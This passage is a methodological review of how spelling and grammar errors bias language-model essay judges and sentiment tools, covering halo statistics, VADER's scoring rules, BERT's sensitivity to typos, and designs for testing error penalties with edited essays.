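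Sunkavalli first fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay, the judge and the trait:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = *q* − *s* − *t* − *r* − *τ*ₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the judge gives score level *k*. The essay's general quality is *q*, the judge's severity is *s* and the difficulty of the trait is *t*. The small term *r* allows for differences between the three rounds of scoring, and *τ*ₖ is the difficulty of moving from level *k* − 1 to level *k*.

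The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. Suppose the model predicts 120 points for both argument and language. If a judge gives 160 for both, both residuals are positive. If the judge gives another essay with the same predictions 80 for both, both are negative. When this happens often, the residuals correlate. Sunkavalli's halo statistic is the average of these correlations over all pairs of traits. A judge that scored each trait separately should have a value near zero.

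The statistic measures halo separately from severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest judge, averaging 189 points below the human reference on the exam's 1,000-point scale, but its halo value was only 0.20. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge, averaging 30 points above the reference, and its halo value was 0.38.

### Why the comparison with people reversed

The halo statistic averaged 0.26 across the 12 models. Sunkavalli calculated a pooled value of 0.15 for the trained human raters of ASAP sets 7 and 8. The models seemed to show more halo than people, by slightly more than the 0.10 margin the study had set in advance.

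However, the language models had scored Brazilian essays and the people American ones, on different traits. So Sunkavalli had 11 of the language models score the ASAP essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one Rasch model for each essay set to the human and model scores together.

| Essays | Models, median | Models, range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
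| ASAP set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the matched comparison, people seemed to show more halo than most models. No model showed more halo than the human rater with the higher value on either set. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models show more halo than trained humans, but considers the question unresolved until someone repeats the comparison with a plan fixed in advance.

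The human raters' halo values rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 although their marks were the same, probably because the Rasch model estimates an essay's quality from the marks of everyone who scored it. Suppose both human raters give an essay 5 for every trait and all 11 models give it 3. From the human marks alone, the estimated quality is about 5 and the human residuals are near zero. With the models included, the average is (2 × 5 + 11 × 3) / 13, or about 3.3, so the human residuals are about +1.7 on every trait, which counts as halo.

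So the statistic can't distinguish a halo effect from an honest disagreement about the whole essay. It gives a worse value to whichever raters are in the minority, and in the second comparison those were the humans. The first comparison had a similar flaw in the other direction, because the human marks were compared only with each other. The results from the Brazilian essays fit this explanation, since the human reference marks were in the same calculation as the 12 models and their value was 0.48, higher than the models' average.

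Even a perfect halo statistic wouldn't show that surface errors cause the halo, because a persuasive argument might raise the language mark, or an attractive opening might raise every mark. Sunkavalli found that asking for each score in a separate call reduced the correlation between scores. This suggests that scores given together influence one another, but it doesn't show which trait influences which.

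### Changing the errors and scoring each trait

The experiment by Jadhav and colleagues comes close to a causal test on essays. Llama 3.3 lowered its scores for errors by 7 per cent of the scale. In Jansen and colleagues' first study, errors lowered the mark for support of arguments by the same share, and in the unwarned group of their second study, by about three times as much. The comparison is loose because the error rate in Jadhav and colleagues' essays is unknown and the models gave only a single score. A model that gave a separate mark for conventions might take marks off for errors there and leave the content mark unchanged.

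Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, scored matched versions of texts on each criterion separately, but the texts were short generated ones such as summaries and paraphrases. They made 18 altered versions of each of 1,000 texts. One version had misspellings and another had wrong verb forms, while others removed information or contradicted the source. Their example of a misspelled version is a 41-word summary with five errors (such as "wantts" and "kno"), or about 12 per 100 words.

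GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, an open model trained to evaluate text, then scored the original and altered versions on separate criteria. For each criterion, the researchers calculated

average loss = average of (score of the original − score of the altered version)

Misspellings should lower a summary's scores for grammaticality and for fluency, which includes grammaticality in this scheme. They should not lower its score for informativeness, because the summary still contains the same information.

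Hu and colleagues found that all three models, including GPT-4, then the strongest, confused criteria. That makes a halo effect from errors plausible in model judges. But the finding covers all 18 kinds of alteration, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for spelling, and the models are now several generations old.

The same method would work for essays, but a study of a model judge needs many different essays. Jansen and colleagues needed only four because 51 teachers marked them, and averaging over the teachers reduced the influence of any one person. Asking one model 51 times mostly measures its consistency. Each essay needs a clean and a flawed version, with separate marks for content and conventions. The change in the content mark between versions would measure the halo effect, and comparing the conventions marks with those of human raters would measure harshness.

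## Do errors change the sentiment of a text or of its feedback?

Errors can affect a grader's comments as well as its marks. Two essays with the same content mark might get very different feedback if one is full of misspellings. Researchers measure the tone of feedback with sentiment analysis, which uses software to rate how positive or negative a text is.

Errors can also cause sentiment-analysis software to misclassify a text. If a customer writes "The food was horible", a program that doesn't recognise the last word may class the review as neutral. Spelling is always irrelevant here, because the program is supposed to measure the customer's opinion.

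### How VADER scores a comment

Kundu and Barbosa used VADER to measure the tone of the explanations that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave for their scores. VADER is a program designed for social media posts that looks up each word in a list of positive and negative weights. According to vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, ten people rated each entry from −4 to +4, and just over 7,500 entries made the final list. "Good" has a weight of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. A word that isn't on the list counts as zero.

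Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, set out the rules for combining these weights. "Very" strengthens a sentiment word that follows it by about 0.29, and "not" multiplies the word's weight by −0.74. "But" halves the weights before it and increases those after it by half. VADER adds up the adjusted weights to get a sum, *s*, and converts it to a compound score between −1 and 1:

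compound = s / √(s² + 15)

For "The opening is good but the ending is horrible", *s* is 0.5 × 1.9 − 1.5 × 2.5 = −2.8, which gives a compound score of −0.59.

VADER works well on the kind of text it was built for. *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.88 between its scores and average human ratings of tweets, but warns that VADER can misjudge posts that report bad events in neutral language. *A Benchmark Study on Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering Research* (2018) describes a similar problem with bug reports, which sentiment tools often misclassify even though the writer expresses no emotion. Feedback such as "The second paragraph contains two spelling errors" also reports a problem without expressing emotion.

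### Comments that mention misspellings

Kundu and Barbosa grouped the essays by whether the model's explanation mentioned misspellings and whether it added a word such as "several" or "numerous". The table shows the averages for set 1, the argument about computers. The last column gives the sentiment of the most positive sentence in each explanation.

| Model and mention of misspellings | Essays | Aspell flags | Score (1 to 6) | Sentiment | Most positive sentence |
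|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, none | 1,546 | 8.2 | 1.91 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| GPT-3.5, mentioned | 65 | 12.1 | 1.91 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, "several" or similar | 172 | 13.5 | 1.78 | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Llama 2, none | 1,598 | 8.6 | 3.63 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2, mentioned | 148 | 9.8 | 3.77 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2, "several" or similar | 37 | 15.2 | 2.62 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both mentioned misspellings more often when an essay had more of them. Kundu and Barbosa's conclusion that the explanations become more negative as mistakes accumulate holds for GPT-3.5 on this set, but Llama 2's explanations were slightly more positive when they mentioned misspellings without a word like "several".

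The differences are statistically significant but mostly small. Kundu and Barbosa measured them with omega squared, the share of the variation between essays that the grouping accounts for. By convention, 1 per cent is small, 6 per cent medium and 14 per cent large. For GPT-3.5, the grouping accounts for 6 per cent of the variation in Aspell flags, 3 per cent in sentiment and 0.4 per cent in scores. For Llama 2, it accounts for 2, 3 and 5 per cent respectively.

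On set 7, the story about patience, the feedback's average sentiment was almost the same whether or not it simply mentioned misspellings. GPT-3.5's average was −0.60 without a mention and −0.57 with one, and Llama 2's was −0.28 without and −0.30 with. When the feedback said there were "several" misspellings, or used a similar word, GPT-3.5's average was only slightly lower, at −0.65, but Llama 2's fell to −0.60. Llama 2 also scored those stories much lower, at 1.60 points on average compared with 3.19 for stories where it didn't mention misspellings.

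The rubric seems to affect how often a model mentions spelling. GPT-3.5 mentioned it in 13 per cent of its explanations for set 1 and 42 per cent for set 7, and Llama 2 in 10 per cent and 57 per cent. Only the set 7 rubric includes conventions. A higher error rate can't explain the increase, because Aspell flagged about 2.1 words per 100 in both sets.

### Does the word "errors" make the tone seem harsher?

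Kundu and Barbosa's comparison is partly circular. They grouped explanations by whether the explanations named errors, then measured tone with a program that may count the names of errors as negative words. Keeman (2026) reports in *AIPsy-Affect* that the word "error" triggers VADER's word list even in technical passages written to contain no emotion.

We can estimate how negative such a word would have to be by solving the compound formula for *s*:

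s = compound × √15 / √(1 − compound²)

For GPT-3.5 on set 1, a compound score of −0.21 corresponds to a sum of about −0.8, and −0.43 to about −1.8. One extra word with a weight of −1 would therefore account for the whole difference, and "horrible" has a weight of −2.5. The estimate is rough because it applies the formula to averages.

In GPT-3.5's explanations for set 1, a plain mention of misspellings goes with a much lower overall sentiment, but the sentiment of the most positive sentence hardly changes (−0.02 and −0.04). We would expect this if the model had added a sentence about spelling and left its other comments unchanged.

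The results for grammar are similar. In set 1, GPT-3.5's average sentiment was −0.17 when it didn't mention grammar errors and −0.35 when it mentioned them without a word like "several". Yet the essays with such a mention had almost the same number of grammar flags as those with none (3.06 and 2.93), and their average score was slightly higher (1.99 and 1.89). LanguageTool misses most grammar errors, so the true difference in errors may be larger.

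Circularity can't explain all of these results. VADER doesn't treat "several", "numerous" or "multiple" as intensifiers, so it scores "several errors" as no more negative than "errors". But when GPT-3.5 used such words, even its most positive sentences were more negative (−0.26). For Llama 2, the sum fell by about 4 points, too much for a single mention of errors to explain, and the average score fell by 1 point. These explanations were probably harsher throughout, but the essays may also have had weaker content.

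VADER can also score praise as criticism. In the version of the code that Hutto and colleagues published, "without" reverses the weight of a following word but "no" does not. If "errors" has a negative weight, "The essay has no errors" will get a negative score. A simple check would be to remove words such as "error" and "mistake" from VADER's word list and score the explanations again.

### Praise and criticism for each trait

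Aspect-based sentiment analysis separately scores the sentiment toward each subject in a text. In the comment "Your argument is convincing, but the spelling needs work", it should find praise for the argument and criticism of the spelling. VADER would combine the two into one score.

Mathew and colleagues used this method on feedback from six GPT and Llama models. They read 50 comments per data set and listed the words that refer to each trait. A program found every sentence containing one of those words, and a neural network classified the sentiment towards the trait as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers discarded neutral results and any with a confidence of 0.9 or lower. If a comment both praised and criticised a trait, they used the more frequent sentiment.

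Feedback generally matched the scores, with mostly criticism for essays a model scored low and mostly praise for those it scored high. The pattern was clearest on DREsS, the essays by English learners, where criticism often fell almost to zero at the highest scores. On set 1, it was clear for content, organisation and awareness of audience but irregular for conventions, perhaps because the rubric for that set doesn't cover conventions.

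The models' feedback was also much more likely to criticise conventions than to praise them. On set 7, conventions made up no more than 10 per cent of any model's praise. Feedback may therefore mention a student's spelling only when it is bad.

Mathew and colleagues examined which comments went with higher or lower scores by training a separate program to predict each model's score from the amount of praise and criticism for each trait. They then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features behind it, to measure each feature's influence. On set 7, criticism of conventions was the most influential of the eight features for GPT-3.5, with about 24 per cent of the total. It had only about 9 per cent for GPT-4.1, where praise for ideas mattered most, and 10 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

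The two newer models may give spelling less weight, or the result may come from SHAP, which assigns little influence to a feature that hardly varies between essays. A model could criticise spelling in almost every comment and take off a point each time, and the criticism would still seem to have little effect on the score. The models also produced the score and the comment together, so a comment may justify a score that the model reached for other reasons.

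Mathew and colleagues compared feedback with the models' scores, not with the number of errors in the essays, so their results show that the models are fairly consistent, but not whether errors make the feedback harsher. Comparing feedback on versions of the same essay that differ only in their errors would test this directly. Adding misspellings should increase criticism of the essay's conventions, but if it also increases criticism of the ideas, the feedback has a halo effect.

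### How a typo can hide a sentiment word

A single typo can greatly affect how a language model judges the sentiment of a text. Language models process text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. A misspelled word often breaks into pieces that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "inspire", which is split into "ins", "pi" and "rd" when it is mistyped as "inspird".

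Sun and colleagues had BERT, an early language model from Google, classify 872 sentences from a standard sentiment data set as positive or negative. They calculated which words most influenced each answer and put typos in those words, in the least influential words or in random ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Typos per sentence | Most influential words | Random words | Least influential words |
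|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 87.2 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 39.3 | 83.9 |

One typo in an important word did more damage than ten in unimportant words. Typos that added a letter, as in "applee", did the least damage, and those that came from hitting the wrong key, as in "9wn" for "own", did the most.

These figures exaggerate the effect of accidental typos, because the researchers' program tried several typos for each word to find one that would change BERT's answer. The clearest sign of this is the 39.3 per cent accuracy for random words, which is lower than the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. Sentences with one typo chosen to fool BERT reduced the accuracy of two older kinds of neural network by only about 6 points, compared with more than 22 for BERT.

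The typos that people noticed often didn't change BERT's answer. For example, "ut's a charming and often affecting journey" looks odd to a reader, but BERT's answer stayed the same. Ten people had three seconds to look for typos in each sentence. With two typos per sentence, they spotted a problem in about 29 of 100 sentences when the typos were in the least influential words, but only 16 when they were in the most influential ones.

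### Do newer models depend on single words?

Newer models are better at working out sentiment from context. Keeman wrote short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it. In one, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. Each scene has a neutral version with the same characters and setting.

VADER was unreliable on these scenes. Its median score was slightly positive for scenes of rage (0.04) and clearly negative for scenes of amazement (−0.45), because it scored incidental words. A small neural classifier rated the scenes as more emotional than the neutral versions, but it identified the right emotion only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent on texts that contained emotion words.

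Larger models did much better in an earlier experiment by Keeman, which examined the internal activity of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. A simple classifier could use that activity to separate emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly. Its accuracy at identifying the emotion was only 1 to 7 per cent lower than on texts with emotion words, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

These scenes contain no typos, but they show that a model can recognise an emotion without the word for it. A misspelling should therefore affect a model's judgement of sentiment less in a detailed text than in "The food was horible", where no other word shows the customer's opinion.

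Heavy misspelling rarely changed the verdicts of GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 in the typo experiment by Ryu and colleagues, the closest test of 2026 models. Those verdicts weren't about sentiment, but if the same holds there, ordinary student errors should rarely change a current model's answer.

### Do typos push sentiment in one direction?

Misspelling a sentiment word usually moves a text's VADER score towards neutral. The word "horrible" scores −0.54 and "great" scores 0.62, but "horible" and "graet" both score zero because they aren't in VADER's word list. These changes largely cancel out across a balanced collection of reviews, but in a collection of complaints they make people who misspell more words seem less dissatisfied than they are.

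A misspelling can also reverse the sentiment score. VADER gives "not good" −0.34 but "nto good" 0.44, because "nto" is not on its list of negations. A missing apostrophe is usually harmless, since the list includes "dont" and "wont". A misspelling that forms another word can add sentiment that the writer never expressed. "Died" is on VADER's list of sentiment words, so "She died her hair" would probably get a negative score.

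The direction of the shift is less predictable for language models. Sun and colleagues reported only BERT's accuracy, which doesn't show whether its mistakes leaned towards positive or negative. In Ryu and colleagues' experiment, the changes looked like noise for GPT-5.4, but Llama 3.1 shifted consistently away from the neutral answer, whereas VADER usually shifts towards neutral.

Correcting the spelling before running VADER would remove much of its bias, although a dictionary-based checker would miss the error in "She died her hair". Researchers would have to have a language model score the same texts with and without errors to find out whether errors shift its answers and in which direction.

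## How can a test hold the error rate fixed?

To measure how errors affect a judge's scores, a researcher has to vary the error rate while keeping the content fixed. Testing whether the judge recognises good content requires a fixed error rate. Five designs can do one or both. Three edit the texts, by adding errors, by crossing two levels of content with two error rates, or by correcting every text. The other two leave the students' texts unchanged and either compare essays with similar error rates or adjust the scores by regression. Editing gives better evidence of cause, as long as the edits change nothing else.

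### Adding errors at several set rates

The researcher starts with texts that have few errors and uses a program to make versions with, say, 2, 4 and 8 errors per 100 words. In a 250-word essay, that means 5, 10 and 20 errors. The version with 10 errors should contain all five from the first version, plus five more. Otherwise, a difference between their scores could depend on which words the program misspelled.

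Testing several error rates shows whether the penalty grows with the number of errors. Suppose one judge takes off 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 points at the three rates, and another takes off 0.4 points at every rate. The first deducts for each error, while the second deducts once for careless writing. A test with only the highest rate would show the same 0.4-point penalty for both.

The error rates should match those in real writing. Jansen and colleagues used realistic rates of 1 and 7 errors per 100 words, but even the lowest rate in Walsh and Ivan's experiment was far above what students produce. The researcher should also correct each essay before adding errors, or at least count the errors it already has, because adding 4 errors per 100 words to an essay that already has 3 per 100 gives a rate of 7.

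The starting texts should also cover the full range of quality. Walsh and Ivan divided their scale into ten equal bands and picked up to two answers from each band for each of 30 questions. Some bands were empty for some questions, so they had 545 answers instead of 600.

This design measures how much a particular set of added errors lowers a particular judge's scores. The result applies to students' own errors only if the added errors are similar to them.

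### Random edits or realistic errors?

A program that changes random characters is easy to write, but it produces errors that people rarely make. Here is how three methods might misspell "dangerous":

| Source of the error | Result | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | "dangQrous" | A damaged file |
| A model of typing on a keyboard | "dangerpus" | A slip of the finger |
| Texts by learners | "dangerus" | A word the writer can't spell |

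*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a keyboard model called MulTypo. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. It then picks a position, usually towards the middle or end of the word, and replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, inserts an extra letter, deletes a letter, or swaps two adjacent letters that a typist would type with different hands. MulTypo leaves numbers alone, including number words such as "three", which is sensible because a different number would change the content.

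On average, people accepted as natural 10 of 15 English sentences with MulTypo's typos, compared with about 5 of 15 with edits that didn't take keyboard layout into account.

The method of adding typos also affects the results. Zhao and colleagues gave a small Gemma 3 model arithmetic problems with typos in 40 per cent of the words. It solved 26 per cent of them with random edits that ignored the keyboard layout, 43 per cent with MulTypo's typos and 36 per cent with reversed corrections from Wikipedia's edit history. Random edits can therefore exaggerate how much ordinary typos disrupt a model. The Wikipedia collection may have done more harm than MulTypo because it includes some words replaced by others with a different meaning.

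Keyboard models produce no grammar errors and no misspellings based on sound. A judge may react more to those errors than to typing slips, so errors drawn from learners' texts are best for a test of essay grading. This requires a collection of learner writing that experts have corrected. A program called ERRANT can compare each sentence with its correction and sort the differences into 25 types, such as articles and punctuation. Reversing the corrections gives a supply of real errors. If learners often write "informations" where the expert has "information", a program can make the same change in a clean essay. It should insert each type of error as often as learners make it.

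A language model can also add errors, but it tends to change other things as well. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) had Llama 3.3 worsen 26 good exam answers on one criterion at a time, producing 104 altered texts. The prompt told the model to keep the meaning and the other criteria constant and the length within 10 per cent. Two trained raters compared each altered text with its original and correctly named the worsened criterion every time. However, in one text that was supposed to have only spelling and punctuation errors, the model had also removed the capital letters at the start of sentences. Huang and colleagues point out that the raters' success shows that the intended change was recognisable, but does not show that nothing else changed.

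### Crossing content with errors

A crossed design combines two levels of content with two error rates, giving four versions of each text. For the airship question, the strong version gives the wind and the burning gas as reasons, while the weak version replaces the second reason with a repetition of the first to keep the length the same. The tester then adds the same errors to both, preferably in sentences that the two versions share.

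Suppose a judge gives these average scores out of 10:

| | Clean | With errors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong content | 8.0 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| Weak content | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 |

The average penalty is (0.6 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.45 points. The penalty is 0.3 points larger for strong content than for weak content, a difference statisticians call an interaction. Testing only strong essays would have overstated the average penalty, and testing only weak ones would have understated it.

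In the table, this judge's scores also depend much more on content than on errors, since the strong version with errors scores 2.4 points higher than the weak version without them. Someone who compared only the combinations most common in ordinary essays, strong content without errors and weak content with them, would see a 3.3-point gap and could attribute far too much of it to errors.

The penalties are 7.5 and 6 per cent of the clean scores, so the judge may be taking off a percentage. The interaction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is stricter with good writers. To tell the difference, the researcher would need a third level of content and more than two error rates.

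Human graders show interactions too. *Professors' Ratings of Language Use and Rhetorical Organizations in ESL Compositions* (Mendelsohn and Cumming, 1987) describes a 1979 experiment in which Freedman rewrote essays to be stronger or weaker in content, organisation, sentence structure and mechanics. Content and organisation mattered most to the 12 raters, but the effect of mechanics depended on how well organised the essay was.

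Mendelsohn and Cumming chose eight essays with similar content, two for each combination of good or poor language and good or poor organisation, and asked 26 professors to rank them from 1 (best) to 8. One well-organised essay with poor language got an average rank of 3.3 from teachers of English as a second language and 6.9 from engineering professors. Because each combination had only two essays, and every essay had a different writer, something else about that essay could explain the disagreement. Six months later, the researchers partly addressed this by rewriting the organisation of two essays and asking the professors to rank all eight again. The essay with improved organisation rose about one place, and the one with worsened organisation fell about one.

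It is safer to write the strong and weak content first, check it, and then add the errors with a program than to have a language model write all four versions from scratch. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used a model in a similar way on a large scale, asking it to translate Chinese requests into English at set levels of content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics. The levels generally had the intended effect, but changing one also affected others.

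### Correcting every text to the same low rate

A researcher can also remove errors instead of adding them. The judge scores each essay as the student wrote it and again after correction, and the gain shows how much the student's own errors lowered the score. Comparing the corrected essays with one another shows how the judge ranks their content when they all have almost the same error rate. But this design can't show how the penalty grows with the error rate, because each student made only one set of errors.

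Correcting hundreds of essays by hand is slow, but language models tend to improve the wording as well as fix the errors. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) attributes this to their training, which favours fluent text by teaching them to produce the most probable next word. If a model changes "The wind was too strong for it" to "The wind made docking impossible", a higher score might come from the better wording rather than fewer errors.

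*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) measured the problem by comparing models' corrections with those of human annotators. Precision and recall mean the same as they do for checking tools, with the human corrections treated as correct. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 on a standard collection of student writing.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
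| Fix all grammar and spelling errors | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Make minimal edits and don't rephrase | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| The same, with eight examples | 0.66 | 0.41 |

With the plain instruction, about four in ten changes didn't match the human corrections. Some of those may be acceptable alternatives, but many were unnecessary. The stricter instruction reduced them but left more errors in the text. Karpo and Chernodub also found that models rewrote less when they received several sentences at once. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) suggest reducing unnecessary changes by generating several corrections of the same sentence and keeping only the changes that recur.

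A model with low recall reduces the difference in error rates between essays but doesn't remove it. If it fixes half of all errors, an essay with 6 errors per 100 words still has 3, and one with 2 still has 1. Someone has to count the remaining errors and correct the worse essays again until all are below a limit, such as 1 per 100 words.

### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to deal with unwanted improvements without preventing them. The researchers wanted to know how features such as length or sentiment affect the scores from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite each text and change only one feature, but it nearly always corrected typos too, so the rewritten text could score higher for a reason unrelated to that feature.

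To solve this, the researchers rewrite the text twice, changing the feature and then changing it back, and compare the two rewritten versions. Both contain GPT-4o's improvements, so these cancel out. To test the method, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and checked whether beginning with a vowel affects the score, which it shouldn't. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe".

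| Version of the review | First letter | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Vowel | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten once | Consonant | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten twice | Vowel | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Across all the reviews, the estimate from a single rewrite became less accurate as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

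For a test of error penalties, the feature is the errors themselves. A language model corrects the essay, and then a program puts errors back into the corrected version, at the original rate and of the same types. Suppose the judge gives the student's essay 6.0, the corrected version 7.0 and the version with errors put back 6.4. The comparisons are:

corrected − original = 7.0 − 6.0 = 1.0

corrected − errors put back = 7.0 − 6.4 = 0.6

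The penalty for errors is 0.6 points, and the other 0.4 came from better wording.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. The first is that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. A language model asked to write like a weak student may also choose simpler words, which would violate this assumption, whereas a program that only inserts errors doesn't change the wording. The second is that the side effects and the feature under study add up without influencing each other. In the crossed example, errors lowered scores more when the content was strong. If polishing the wording has a similar effect, the 0.6-point figure will be right for polished essays but slightly too high for the students' own. The researchers also acknowledge that someone still has to read a rewrite to judge whether it is good enough.

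### Matching real texts by error rate

Matching holds the error rate nearly fixed without editing the essays. Suppose a school wants to know whether a judge gives better marks to students who planned their essays, and those students also make fewer errors (3 per 100 words, compared with 5 for the rest). The researcher can sort the essays into bands by error rate, such as 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and over 6, compare planned and unplanned essays within each band, and average the differences. Or the researcher can pair each planned essay with an unplanned one that has nearly the same error rate and length.

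If planned essays still get higher marks, a lower error rate is probably not the main reason. But wide bands leave some difference in error rate between the two groups. Among essays with 4 to 6 errors per 100 words, the planned ones might average 4.6 errors and the unplanned ones 5.3. Narrower bands reduce this difference but leave fewer essays in each band. Essays without a partner drop out, so the result may apply only to the middle of the range of error rates. Because checking tools are inaccurate, two essays with the same number of flags may also have different numbers of errors.

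Matching texts by error rate also leaves other differences between them. Students who chose to plan may be more conscientious, and five missing commas may affect a judge less than five misspelled words. Matching is most useful as a check on an editing experiment, because it uses unaltered texts.

### Why regression can't remove unmeasured skill

Regression uses every essay. The researcher finds the values of β₀, β₁ and β₂ that best predict the scores in

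score = β₀ + β₁ × error rate + β₂ × length

and treats −β₁ as the penalty for each extra error per 100 words among essays of equal length. This is quick and works on existing data, but it fails when skill affects both errors and content and nobody has measured skill.

In the earlier algebra, a judge that ignored errors still seemed to take off 0.3 points for each standard deviation of errors, because one unit of skill improved content by 0.6 and lowered the error rate by 0.5. Suppose that length correlates with skill at 0.6 but has no other connection to content or errors. A regression would then find these penalties for the same judge:

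| What the regression adjusts for | Apparent penalty |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| Length | 0.21 |
| A content mark that correlates at 0.8 with true content | 0.11 |
| A perfect measure of content | 0 |

Adjusting for length removes less than a third of the false penalty, because length is a poor measure of skill. Adjusting for a good content mark removes more, but not all of it.

A content mark with a halo effect causes the opposite mistake. If otherwise perfect graders take off 0.2 points for each unit of errors, essays with more errors need better content to get the same mark, so in the regression errors appear to raise this judge's scores by 0.2 points per unit. To prevent this, the graders should mark corrected copies of the essays.

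Regression is much safer when it uses the differences between two versions of the same text. Zhou and colleagues applied this idea to pairs of similar requests. They related the difference in the quality of a model's replies to the differences between the requests in vocabulary, mechanics and three other features. With matched versions of essays, the same method can adjust for a known side effect, such as a small change in length.

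### Checking the edited texts

Every edited text needs a new error count. The program that adds errors should keep a list of them, but the list can be wrong, because a random edit may remove an error by turning "form" into "from" where the student had confused the two. A tool such as LanguageTool will miss some of the added errors, so its count should rise by less than the number on the list, but it should still rise each time errors are added.

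If a language model counts the errors, the prompt shouldn't mention the target number. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) describes a passage in which a human annotator had marked four errors. GPT-4o reported one error without a hint, but six when the prompt suggested six, including some that weren't errors. In another passage with four errors, a hint of two lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's count from 11 to 2.

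People should check that the meaning is the same. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) warn against asking how similar two texts are, because readers may call them similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. They recommend asking whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and requiring an average of at least 4. Two well-known programs that replace words with synonyms averaged only 3.28 and 2.70, and one changed "riveting" to "baffling" in a film review.

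The limit should apply to each text, not just to the collection as a whole. Zhou and colleagues' translations averaged 4.13 in a check of 100. That average could come from translations that were nearly all good, or from 80 that scored 4.7 and 20 that scored 1.85. The harness by Dev and colleagues lets a reviewer accept, edit or reject each altered text before the judge sees it.

Software can do a first check. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) measures how many characters and words have changed and estimates how close the meanings are. *VoirDire* (2026) sets limits on length and shared words according to the type of edit. For added errors, the length limit can be strict, since a misspelling doesn't change the number of words and a missing article removes only one. A 10 per cent limit would let a 250-word essay lose 25 words, which might include a whole reason.

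### A control edit

A judge's score may change after any edit, even a harmless one. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore argues that a targeted change should have a larger effect than a harmless one. In a test of errors, the control edit could replace as many words as the error version, but with equally good ones, such as "large" for "big". If the original gets 7.0, the control 6.9 and the version with errors 6.5, the best estimate of the penalty is 6.9 − 6.5 = 0.4 points, because the other 0.1 points of the loss came from changing words at all.

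Control edits need the same checks. Morris and colleagues found that a grammar checker flagged 39 per cent more errors after the synonym programs had run, even though the programs weren't supposed to add any. New errors in a control version would make the penalty look too small.

An unedited copy is another useful control because it shows how much scores vary when the text stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) studied why two Gemma models scored some texts so differently. It had both models score 24 texts three times in each of three forms: unedited, shortened, and with hedging and emphasis removed. For the unedited copies, the gaps between the two models' scores correlated at 0.93 with the gaps found earlier, so they weren't random variation. Neither edit noticeably changed the gaps.

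### Scoring each version repeatedly

The same judge can give the same text different scores. Part of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that at a temperature of 1, judges repeated their earlier verdicts 86 per cent of the time. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation, but *MARO* (2026) cites evidence that answers can still differ between runs.

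Essays may not need to be scored many times. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, one scoring was reliable enough for nine of the 12 judges, and two were enough for the others. Temperature caused between 38 and 100 per cent of the variation between repeated scorings, depending on the judge. Averaging reduces this noise but can't remove bias. If a judge takes off half a point for errors every time, the average of ten scorings will be half a point too low.

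The judge should score each version in a separate conversation, in random order. If it sees the versions together, it may notice that they differ only in their errors and pay more attention to those errors than it would when grading a single text.

### How many pairs of texts?

The number of pairs depends on how small a penalty the researcher wants to detect and how much the score changes vary from one text to another:

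n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s ÷ d)²

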